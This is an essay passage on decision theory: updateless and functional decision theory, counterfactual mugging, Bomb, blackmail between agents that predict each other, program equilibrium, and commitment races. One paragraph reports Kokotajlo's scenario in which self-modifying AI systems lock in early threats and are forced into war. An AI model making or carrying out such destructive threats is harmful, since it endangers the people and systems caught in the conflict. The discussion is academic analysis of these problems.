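Gauthier's answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) was constrained maximization. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for her at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements that benefit everyone involved, provided she expects the others to keep them too. Greene restates the idea as a general rule that if the best plan at some earlier time included an act, the agent should perform it when the time comes.

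The rule doesn't specify the earlier time, so it can support either choice. The hitchhiker's best plan includes paying if he chooses it before the driver makes his prediction, but not if he chooses it once they are on the road.

Greene divides the ways of picking the moment from which to evaluate plans into two kinds. One kind requires an actual commitment. McClennen's resolute chooser evaluates plans from the time she made her resolution, so a hitchhiker who resolved in the desert to pay should pay. This fails when the agent has no warning. If the driver studied the hitchhiker through binoculars and made up his mind before the hitchhiker noticed the car, the hitchhiker had no chance to resolve to pay in time.

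Other theories require only a hypothetical commitment, one the agent would have made if she had considered the matter and been able to bind herself. The clearest example is Meacham's cohesive decision theory. It assigns each comprehensive strategy *s* the value

CoEU(*s*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) × *iu*(*w*), summed over every *w*,

where *ic* stands for the agent's initial credences and *iu* for her initial utilities. The agent should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Meacham stresses that she needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan to follow the rule. She doesn't ignore what she has learned either. A strategy can give different acts for different situations, so what she has learned settles which part of the strategy applies. It just doesn't affect which strategy is best.

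The rule has a strange consequence for people who expect to be weak-willed. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but thinks she would probably drink if she went. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though an adviser who knew her would tell her to stay at home.

Greene's objection concerns the causal version of the theory. Suppose the driver makes his prediction on 1 July 2013, and an agent's initial credences are those she should have with no evidence. She doesn't know what day it is. If the prediction is still to come, a strategy of paying will help cause her rescue. If it has already happened, the strategy can only cost her the reward. So whether she should pay depends on the probability, given no evidence, that today is before 1 July 2013. If that probability is one half and the driver is almost perfect, she should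 refuse to pay a reward above $500,000, even though people who would pay it do better. The evidential version avoids this problem because being someone who pays is evidence that the driver predicts she will pay, whenever he makes the prediction.

Under Greene's own theory, "inceptive maximization", the agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning, judged mostly by what she now knows about the problem. She can still respond to what she learns. If the hitchhiker discovers on the way home that the driver decided by tossing a coin, he has no reason to pay, since being a payer would never have helped him.

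Greene prefers to take "the beginning" as the beginning of everything, rather than of the agent's life. If it meant the agent's birth, the right choice could depend on whether a predictor had finished its work a minute before the birth or a minute after. He also rejects a simpler rule that lets the agent judge plans from any earlier time. Suppose that before Joyce's psychologist came along, another psychologist had paid you a billion dollars if she predicted that you would accept the thousand. If both are 90% reliable, the plan of accepting is worth $900,101,000 at the start and the plan of refusing only $100,900,000. Between the two predictions, however, refusing looks better, so an agent who could appeal to either time would have a reason for both acts.

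*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) bases its argument on a comparison with drug testing. We can test acts, and then accepting the thousand always leaves a person $1,000 better off. Or we can test whole decision theories by giving different agents different theories and seeing who ends up with more. Greene prefers the second test because he finds it odd that being rational should hold a person back. But he excludes predictions made before the agent was born, because she had no theory to adopt then and the experiment would be testing whatever produced her. Excluding them fits the idea of a test better than his earlier view did, but it brings back the arbitrary line at birth that he had wanted to avoid.

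### The lost coin toss

The hitchhiker who pays has at least got home. In 2009, Vladimir Nesov described a case on Leong's forum in which the person who pays has received nothing. He called it "counterfactual mugging".

Omega, the superintelligence from Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, comes to Anna and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay after tails. Omega never lies and is excellent at such predictions. Anna hadn't heard of the game until now, and she will never play it again.

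| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Would not pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is by far the better policy. Paying would still be better if Omega could make mistakes, as long as its accuracy was above 0.505. But Anna now knows that the coin landed tails. Paying won't get her the $10,000, and it isn't even a sign that she has it. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, she should keep her $100.

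If Anna had known about the game beforehand, she could have left a deposit with a friend that would be forfeited if she refused to pay. In Nesov's story she can't do this, because she learns about the game and the result at the same time. He remarked that the commitment can then only be a passive property of her strategy. That is, the way she makes decisions would lead her to pay if this happened, even though she has done nothing to commit herself.

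Anna's pre-commitment is entirely implicit. Oddly, her choice can reveal it only if the coin lands tails, whereas Ben's disposition shows whenever he turns down a cigarette. If the coin lands heads, Anna gets $10,000 for what she would have done after tails, without having to do it, and she learns of her commitment from the money. Because the commitment concerns an act she may never perform, it is more than the trivial kind that everyone has if determinism is true.

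Someone who loses an ordinary bet should pay because she agreed to the stakes and the person she owes was relying on her, but Anna agreed to nothing. Gauthier's later test is whether keeping a commitment leaves the agent better off than never having made it. The hitchhiker passes, since being home and $1,000 poorer is much better than being stuck in the desert. Anna would be $100 poorer than if she had never had the policy, so by this test she should refuse to pay.

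### Three rules for paying

Several theories tell Anna to pay, and they get there in different ways.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) comes from Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum. Agents normally update their credences on what they observe and then compare acts. An updateless agent proceeds as follows:

1. She lists the policies she might have.
2. She works out the expected utility of each policy with the credences she had before observing anything relevant.
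3. She picks the best policy.
4. She looks up which act it gives for what she has actually observed, and performs it.

In Anna's case, the tails result comes in only at the fourth step. At the second step, heads still has a probability of one half, so paying is the better choice. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's summary that the agent should do "whatever would have seemed wisest before".

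Meacham's theory, published a year after Nesov's post, has nearly the same structure, with initial credences in the second step, but Meacham leaves open whether to read the link between a strategy and its results causally or evidentially. Greene thinks neither reading works. On the causal reading, the theory has the problem with dates. On the evidential reading, it goes wrong when a gene causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. A policy of not smoking would be evidence of not having the gene, so people who followed the theory could end up giving up a harmless pleasure.

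Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, replaces both readings. The agent treats her decision as the output of a piece of reasoning, and asks what would follow if that reasoning had a different output wherever it is carried out. Omega worked out what Anna's reasoning would lead to, so if the output had been "refuse", Omega would have made a different prediction. A gene doesn't work through her reasoning, so FDT lets her smoke. The predictor doesn't need a copy of her whole mind. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes a lesser predictor, Omicron, which can't tell what picture a person will draw but can easily tell whether she will one-box.

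Whether Anna should pay under FDT depends on when she uses the news that the coin landed tails. If she rules out heads before considering different outputs, it no longer matters to her how those outputs would change the prediction after heads, and she keeps her $100. She pays only if her theory is updateless as well as functional. The hitchhiker's theory must also be updateless, because he too must give weight to a possibility he has now ruled out, that the driver left him behind.

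The type of coin also matters. Suppose Omega looked up whether the ten-thousandth digit of pi was even. Schmied points out that the winning result was then never possible, so theories that judge a person's dispositions after she has learned the digit will give that result no weight. An updateless agent can still pay if her earlier credences were those of someone who hadn't calculated the digit. But Meacham mentions that we could take the initial credences to be those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, who might have known the digit all along. Greene's theory has similar trouble with an ordinary coin if determinism is true, because the chance of heads would have been zero from the beginning of the universe, and Anna now knows this.

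| Theory | Where it judges plans from | Rescued hitchhiker | Lost toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | The moment of choice | Keep the money | Keep the money |
| McClennen's | The time of an actual resolution | Pay if he had resolved to | Keep the money |
| Gauthier's later test | A comparison with never having committed | Pay | Keep the money |
| Greene's (2013) | The beginning of everything | Pay | Pay if the toss was a matter of chance |
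| Meacham's, evidential version | Initial credences | Pay | Pay |
| UDT | Credences before any relevant observation | Pay | Pay |
| FDT without updating | The output of her reasoning | Pay | Pay |

### Newcomb's Revenge

The main argument for these theories is that people who follow them do better. Schwarz answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, with $1,000 in the transparent one, but a demon has tried to find out what the player would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put the million in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and left it empty if she would take only one.

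Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and followers of FDT do. But they get only $1,000 because they would one-box in the original problem, while a committed two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the demon in Newcomb's Revenge is less fair or more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor.

One reader of his blog replied that life is full of people who reward trustworthiness and contains very few vengeful demons. The reply matters because the best policy depends on which case is more likely. Let *n* be the probability of facing the original problem and *v* the probability of facing the Revenge, and suppose that both predictors are perfect. A policy of one-boxing in the original problem is then better by

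999,000 × *n* − 1,000,000 × *v* dollars,

so it pays if the original problem is even slightly more likely than the Revenge.

So Schwarz's case doesn't refute UDT. An updateless agent who thought the Revenge more likely would adopt the policy of taking both boxes in the original problem and would do well. But the case does show that being a one-boxer isn't better whatever the world is like. Greene more or less accepts this. He suspects that no decision theory does best in every fair test, although he would exclude tests that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. Newcomb's Revenge doesn't seem to be such a test, because the demon responds to what the player would do, whatever her theory.

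The case also makes it less clear whether Anna should pay after losing the toss. She knows that she has met Omega and not some other being that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay. If she judges the policy from a point before she knew this, she has to weigh both possibilities, and paying may no longer look better.

### Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a harsher test, called Bomb. In Schmied's version, the last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, and taking it will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor, which makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the other. If it had predicted that she would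 take the left-hand box, it would have put nothing in it.

Under FDT, she should take the bomb. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of death and otherwise saves her the cleaning. If avoiding the cleaning is worth $100 to her, this is the better policy unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. According to Schmied, MacAskill considers this result a decisive objection to FDT, and Schwarz calls the recommendation "insane".

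Defenders of this policy say that people who follow it almost never see a bomb. That is true and explains the policy's appeal, but the woman in the story does see one. Readers of the forum version of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* offered two further answers. One reader suggested that she should assume she is only a simulation run by the predictor, so that taking the bomb will spare the real woman the cleaning. This resembles Neal's argument about simulated players in Newcomb's problem, but it works only if the predictor uses simulations, and Schmied deliberately did not specify whether it does.

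Another reader wrote a different ending, in which the woman believes she has always been committed to taking the left-hand box. When she sees the bomb, she wonders whether the predictor knew her better than she knew herself. She decides her commitment must have been weaker than she thought, takes the right-hand box and spends a week picking up glitter.

Her reasoning about herself is sound. Suppose she had been 99.9999% sure that she would take the left-hand box even on seeing a bomb. The predictor almost always leaves a bomb for people who wouldn't take that box, but does so for only one in a trillion trillion of those who would. After seeing the bomb, she should put the chance that she is the committed type at about one in 10¹⁸. She therefore learns what she is like before she chooses, much as the hitchhiker does from the lift home. This doesn't prove that she ought to take the right-hand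 box. An updateless theory would recommend the same choice however sure she was that she wouldn't make it.

The three cases have the same structure, but they ask for different sacrifices:

| | Chance that a committed agent has to pay | What she pays | What she has got for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | 90% | $1,000 | A rescue |
| Lost toss | 50% | $100 | Nothing |
| Bomb | One in a trillion trillion | Her life | Nothing |

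The theories on which she should pay in all three depend only on the policy's value beforehand. Most people's judgement seems to depend on the last column as well. They may be mistaken, perhaps because a rescue is easier to picture than a prize that someone else would have won. But a defender of these theories who supports them with people's judgement about the hitchhiker needs to give a reason for dismissing similar judgements about Bomb.

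### Which earlier standpoint?

All of these theories tell an agent to defer to an earlier standpoint, and she has many to choose from. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first credences she ever had, which might be those of a baby. Credences based on no evidence are less arbitrary, but it is hard to say what they would be. Greene has suggested the beginning of the universe and, more recently, the time when the agent could have adopted a decision theory.

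A reader of Schmied's post suggested going back only as far as necessary, to any time before the agent had an experience from which she learned that she would face the problem. This is easy to apply to the hitchhiker, who can go back to the moment before his car broke down. It also works for Anna, who can go back to the morning before Omega arrived, as long as she knows what Omega's rules would be.

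Others on the forum want to go back much further. One contributor pointed out that an agent who gave up everything she had learned might no longer have reason to think her values were common in the universe, and so might give other values more weight. Schmied replied that such an agent wouldn't even know what kind of universe she was in. It is hard to see why the agent on Friday should care what she would have chosen from that standpoint, or how she could work it out.

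Some people ask why anyone should obey her initial credences when she now has better ones. Meacham replies that if they think obeying is unreasonable because it doesn't maximise expected utility now, they are assuming standard decision theory, which is the point in dispute. He thinks we should accept a rule to the extent that its advice seems right across many cases. That is a fair standard, but those cases include the lost toss and Bomb, which count against his rule for anyone who finds its advice there absurd.

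### Cooperating with one's past self

Schmied suggests that the two sides have been arguing about different things. Decision theory is about which choice is rational, and the critics of FDT can be right about that. The theories on which Anna should pay belong to a separate subject he calls commitment theory, the study of when a person should stay loyal to her past self even though doing so is irrational at the time.

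Schmied asks readers to make a "great commitment" to always do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made it pays the driver, pays Omega and takes the bomb. She can think of this as cooperating with her past self, without having to believe that she is changing the past. Schmied thinks such a commitment is psychologically possible, because people already do something like it when they tell themselves to get up early and then do so even though they don't want to.

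*On Defecting On Yourself* describes a related kind of cooperation, between a person's selves at different times. It compares distrusting one's past self to competing in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone terrified of poison always has a reason to test the meal in front of her, but she would be better off if she could rely on the care she took in preparing it.

In the forum discussion of Schmied's post, Wei Dai objects that the proposal gives up too much. He would rather look for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational, and he doesn't want to concede that paying is irrational before anyone has shown that no such account exists. Schmied answers that rationality could have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments. He offers his proposal mainly to start a discussion. He thinks defenders of FDT and UDT are right to call these acts correct but haven't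 properly explained why, and that nobody can do so without getting into metaphysics.

The great commitment would be an actual resolution, so if Anna makes it today, it can influence only predictions that others make from now on. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting people in enough detail for the earlier predictions to matter. That is reasonable practical advice, but it doesn't help in Bomb if the predictor died before the woman made her commitment. It is also doubtful how much a person can commit herself by reading a blog post. Schmied tells his readers to make the commitment on a count of three, and one of them reported that part of his brain tried to obey while another part screamed that this would be stupid.

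Schmied calls the great commitment "tautologically good" because it covers only what it would have been good to commit to. But this stops being a tautology once someone specifies the standpoint from which "good" is judged and which predictors are assumed. Anyone who expected to meet Schwarz's demon more often than Newcomb's predictor would have to fill in the details of the commitment differently.

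The idea of loyalty to a past self fits the early riser better than it fits Anna. The early riser made a plan last night that staying in bed would spoil, but Anna never made a plan for Omega's coin. If she keeps her $100, she breaks no promise and disappoints nobody, and the Anna who might have won $10,000 doesn't exist.

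## Blackmail between agents who predict each other

Newcomb's predictor and the driver in the desert both predict what an agent will do, and the agent has to take their rules as given. If two agents can each predict the other and commit themselves, each would like the other to take its rules as given.

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong describes a game of this kind, which he credits to Yudkowsky. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. The scandal would hurt them equally. Each cell lists the baron's payoff first.

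| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron stays silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. Suppose I say I will do something unless you do as I ask. This is a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. The baron is making a threat, since revealing the affair would leave him 100 worse off.

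### Three solutions

Suppose neither the baron nor the countess has committed, and the countess chooses first. Once she has chosen, the baron does 100 better by staying silent, whether or not she paid. She foresees this and keeps her money, so both end up with 0.

Now suppose the baron can commit himself before she chooses, and she will know what he has committed to. He has four tactics, which Armstrong names:

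| Tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

To compare the tactics, the baron has to predict the countess, who is predicting him. Armstrong avoids an endless regress by having the baron suppose, for each tactic, that she already knows he has adopted it. Only blackmail makes her pay, so he commits to it.

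Armstrong points out that because the baron never has to carry out the threat, he could also threaten to burn down his own palace without losing anything. This is true only if he can be sure that the countess will pay. He gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if she refuses, so even without the palace, the threat is worth making only if the chance of a refusal is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Adding the palace would lower that figure. The countess should pay if she thinks he is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat.

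In the third version, the countess commits first by making it impossible for herself to pay, and the baron knows this. Blackmail would now get him −100 and silence 0, so he stays silent and both get 0, as they did when nobody had committed. She gains 10 by committing if the baron would otherwise have committed himself, and nothing if he couldn't have. If each commits without knowing about the other's commitment, he reveals the affair and both lose 100.

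Armstrong says the successful blackmailer has a "superior epistemic vantage". The countess treats the baron's tactic as a fact she can't influence, and he knows this. Newcomb's predictor has the same advantage, because whether it fills the box depends on what the player does, while the player can't make her choice depend on whether the predictor follows that rule. The baron and the countess can't each have this advantage over the other.

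### Does it matter who commits first?

One reader of Armstrong's post asked what stops the countess from having already committed never to give in to blackmail. Another replied, "Who precommits first wins." If the baron commits first, she can expect him to carry out his threat anyway, and her commitment comes too late to deter him. The same reader added that if all commitments are public, a threat from the baron shows that the countess hasn't committed, because he wouldn't have threatened her if she had.

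A third commenter denied that commitments have an order. On this view, how the countess would respond to a threat is already a fact about her strategy, even if she has never thought about it. She can discover this fact and tell the baron, but she can't change it. So she can refuse on Friday without having done anything on Monday to commit herself.

The commenter FAWS objected that people do change their strategies. Someone can consider a drastic plan, find that she can't go through with it, and five minutes later bring herself to adopt it. The participants eventually agreed that what a person would do at ten o'clock and what she would do at eleven are separate facts. If the countess makes a resolution at half past ten, these facts may differ, but neither changes.

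The discussion then drew a more useful distinction between specific commitments and general policies. The countess can make a specific commitment, such as refusing to pay Baron Chastity, only once she has foreseen the situation, so it matters whether she makes it before the baron commits himself. A general policy already includes a response to any commitments she may learn about, so it doesn't matter whether she adopted it at twenty or thirty, as long as she had it before she and the baron learned about each other. FAWS thought that people should also make specific commitments, for their psychological effect.

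Another commenter proposed a general policy of doing whatever you wish you had committed yourself to do. If the countess follows this policy and the baron can tell, he has no reason to commit to blackmail. The commenter who denied that commitments have an order remarked that the word "commitment" then becomes trivial, as it was in Leong's widest sense. The remark has less force here because the countess's policy determines what she would do after a threat, and the baron can respond to that even if he never threatens her.

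However, a general policy still has to be visible. Suppose the baron threatens anyone he expects to pay, always carries out his threats, and is right with probability *p* about both kinds of countess. One who would pay loses 10 with probability *p*. One who would refuse loses 100 with probability 1 − *p*, when he misreads her. Refusing is the better policy if

100 × (1 − *p*) < 10 × *p*,

so *p* has to be above 10/11, or about 91%. A policy of one-boxing needs an accuracy of only 50.05%. With these payoffs, a policy of refusing blackmail requires a much better predictor, because being misread costs so much more than paying.

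Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that Armstrong's countess loses only because of how she makes decisions, and that she could decide not to pay whatever the baron does. He thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong answered that nobody yet had a decision theory that reliably did this.

In 1984, Parfit thought that if we could all read each other, it would probably be better for each of us to become someone who ignores threats, but he denied that this makes ignoring a threat rational. In his example, two people live on an island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave makes himself ignore threats, his master can see this, and the slavery ends. Then the master forgets this for a moment and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit says that it was rational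 for the slave to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it by refusing to give up the coconut.

### Programs that read each other

The countess's policy would be easier to see if she were a computer program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then chooses a move. Submitting a program is an explicit pre-commitment, because the player can't step in afterwards. The program also has an implicit pre-commitment, because its text already determines how it will act against each opponent. Here the two pre-commitments are the same, and anyone who can read the text can detect them.

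In the Prisoner's Dilemma, competing is usually called defecting. In the version used in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tennenholtz's program compares the text of the two players' programs, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise.

1. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
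2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects.
3. The player who switched then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates.
4. So neither player can gain by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

In the ordinary game, two players who have made no commitments can't sustain cooperation this way. But someone who saw only the two moves couldn't tell the copy-matching program from one that cooperates with everybody.

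Tennenholtz also proved that an outcome can be a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others did their worst. In the blackmail game, the baron can always secure 0 by staying silent. The countess can secure only −100, because he might reveal the affair whatever she does. Both her paying 10 for his silence and her paying nothing meet this condition. So she pays in one program equilibrium and doesn't in another, and letting the programs read each other doesn't determine which programs the players will submit.

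The copy-matching program is also fragile. If one player adds a comment that doesn't change what the program does, the two programs defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, neither may ever finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It might seem that two FairBots could just as well defect, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. The theorem of Löb that trapped the program choosing between $5 and $10 shows that they cooperate:

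1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of P, each FairBot can prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true.
3. This follows from the programs' text, so the logic they use can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the logic can then prove P itself.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so it also works for FairBots in different programming languages. If the logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

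| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching program | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

A real program can't search for proofs forever, but the result still holds if the limit on proof length is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used a computer to check results of this kind. They also studied programs that get only partial information about each other. With no information, the players play the ordinary game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also led to more cooperation in a model where successful programs become more common.

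Other researchers have returned to running the opponent's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes this approach as relatively robust because it responds the same way to any two programs that behave identically.

Reading code has proved harder in practice than these results suggest. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players in a 2013 tournament submitted programs that received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions another difficulty, which is that the code might change after the other side has inspected it.

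### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit wins, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can end badly for agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, but if the other driver has just thrown out his, they crash.

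Kokotajlo counts an agent as committing "first" if she commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of who was earlier by the clock. Agents who can predict each other may learn this just by thinking. If the countess works out that the baron is committed to blackmail, she will want to pay him, so she would have done better to commit to refusing before she thought about him. Both would benefit if they both thought longer before committing, but each has a reason to stop early.

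Kokotajlo is mainly worried about AI systems that can rewrite their own code. He imagines two such systems that commit early on to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but use slightly different formulas for fairness. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into a war. He admits that people rarely ruin each other like this, but people also find it hard to make binding lifelong commitments. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't have carried out the threat.

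Updateless decision theory seems to solve this problem, because an updateless countess doesn't let news of the baron's commitment change her policy. Kokotajlo replies that becoming updateless is itself like making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

Yudkowsky thinks races to commit first happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another person have to divide $10, and get nothing if they can't agree. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other person has committed to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person can then expect slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so the demand gains them nothing, however early they committed to it. Under this policy Yudkowsky can expect about $4 × 5/6 = $3.33, compared with $4 if he always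 gave in.

A critic replied that the other person could use the same method on Yudkowsky, punishing him more the further his idea of fairness is from theirs. Either policy works if the other side adapts to it. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory and wasn't sure the problem has a good solution. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve.

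In the blackmail game, an updateless agent's best policy depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose barons can predict perfectly whether a countess would pay, but a share *u* of the barons committed long ago to threatening everyone and carrying out the threat on anyone who refuses. The other barons threaten only people who would pay. A countess who would pay loses 10 whichever baron she meets, while one who would refuse loses 100 × *u* on average, so refusing is the better policy only if *u* is below 10%. A baron who expected most countesses to pay might have had good reason to make such a commitment, even though he regrets it when he meets one who won't.

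More recent proposals haven't settled the matter. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Another contributor has suggested a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each party can withdraw its own after seeing the others'. This could lead to new races over what to do when the delay ends.

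Someone can also avoid learning about a commitment. A blindfolded driver in Chicken can't see whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so throwing it out won't influence her. The baron gains nothing by threatening a countess who never opens her letters. But if he committed himself without knowing about her habit, he will reveal the affair anyway.

### What a refusal shows

Suppose a neighbour hears that the countess received a blackmail letter and sent no money. He can't read her mind as one program reads another, so he can't tell why she refused. She may have a policy of refusing threats. She may have used a device, such as putting her fortune in a trust that needs someone else's signature. She may be bluffing, and will pay if the baron writes again. Or she may doubt that the baron will carry out his threat, since even someone with no commitment should refuse if she thinks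 the chance of that is less than 10%.

Further letters would help the neighbour tell these apart. If the baron makes his threat more convincing, a countess who was bluffing or doubted him will probably pay. A countess with a policy or a trust will still refuse, though the one with a trust may pay once it ends. The neighbour could also look at how she has treated other blackmailers, although a countess without a policy might have refused a few small demands to make people think she had one.

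The letter is also evidence. A careful baron writes only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is below 1 in 11, so if the countess was committed when he wrote, he probably couldn't tell. If he had been able to tell, he wouldn't have written, and the neighbour would have had no refusal to interpret.

If the baron keeps quiet after the countess refuses, the neighbour may conclude that he was bluffing. But in Armstrong's story, her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, might threaten to shoot the baron if he reveals the affair.
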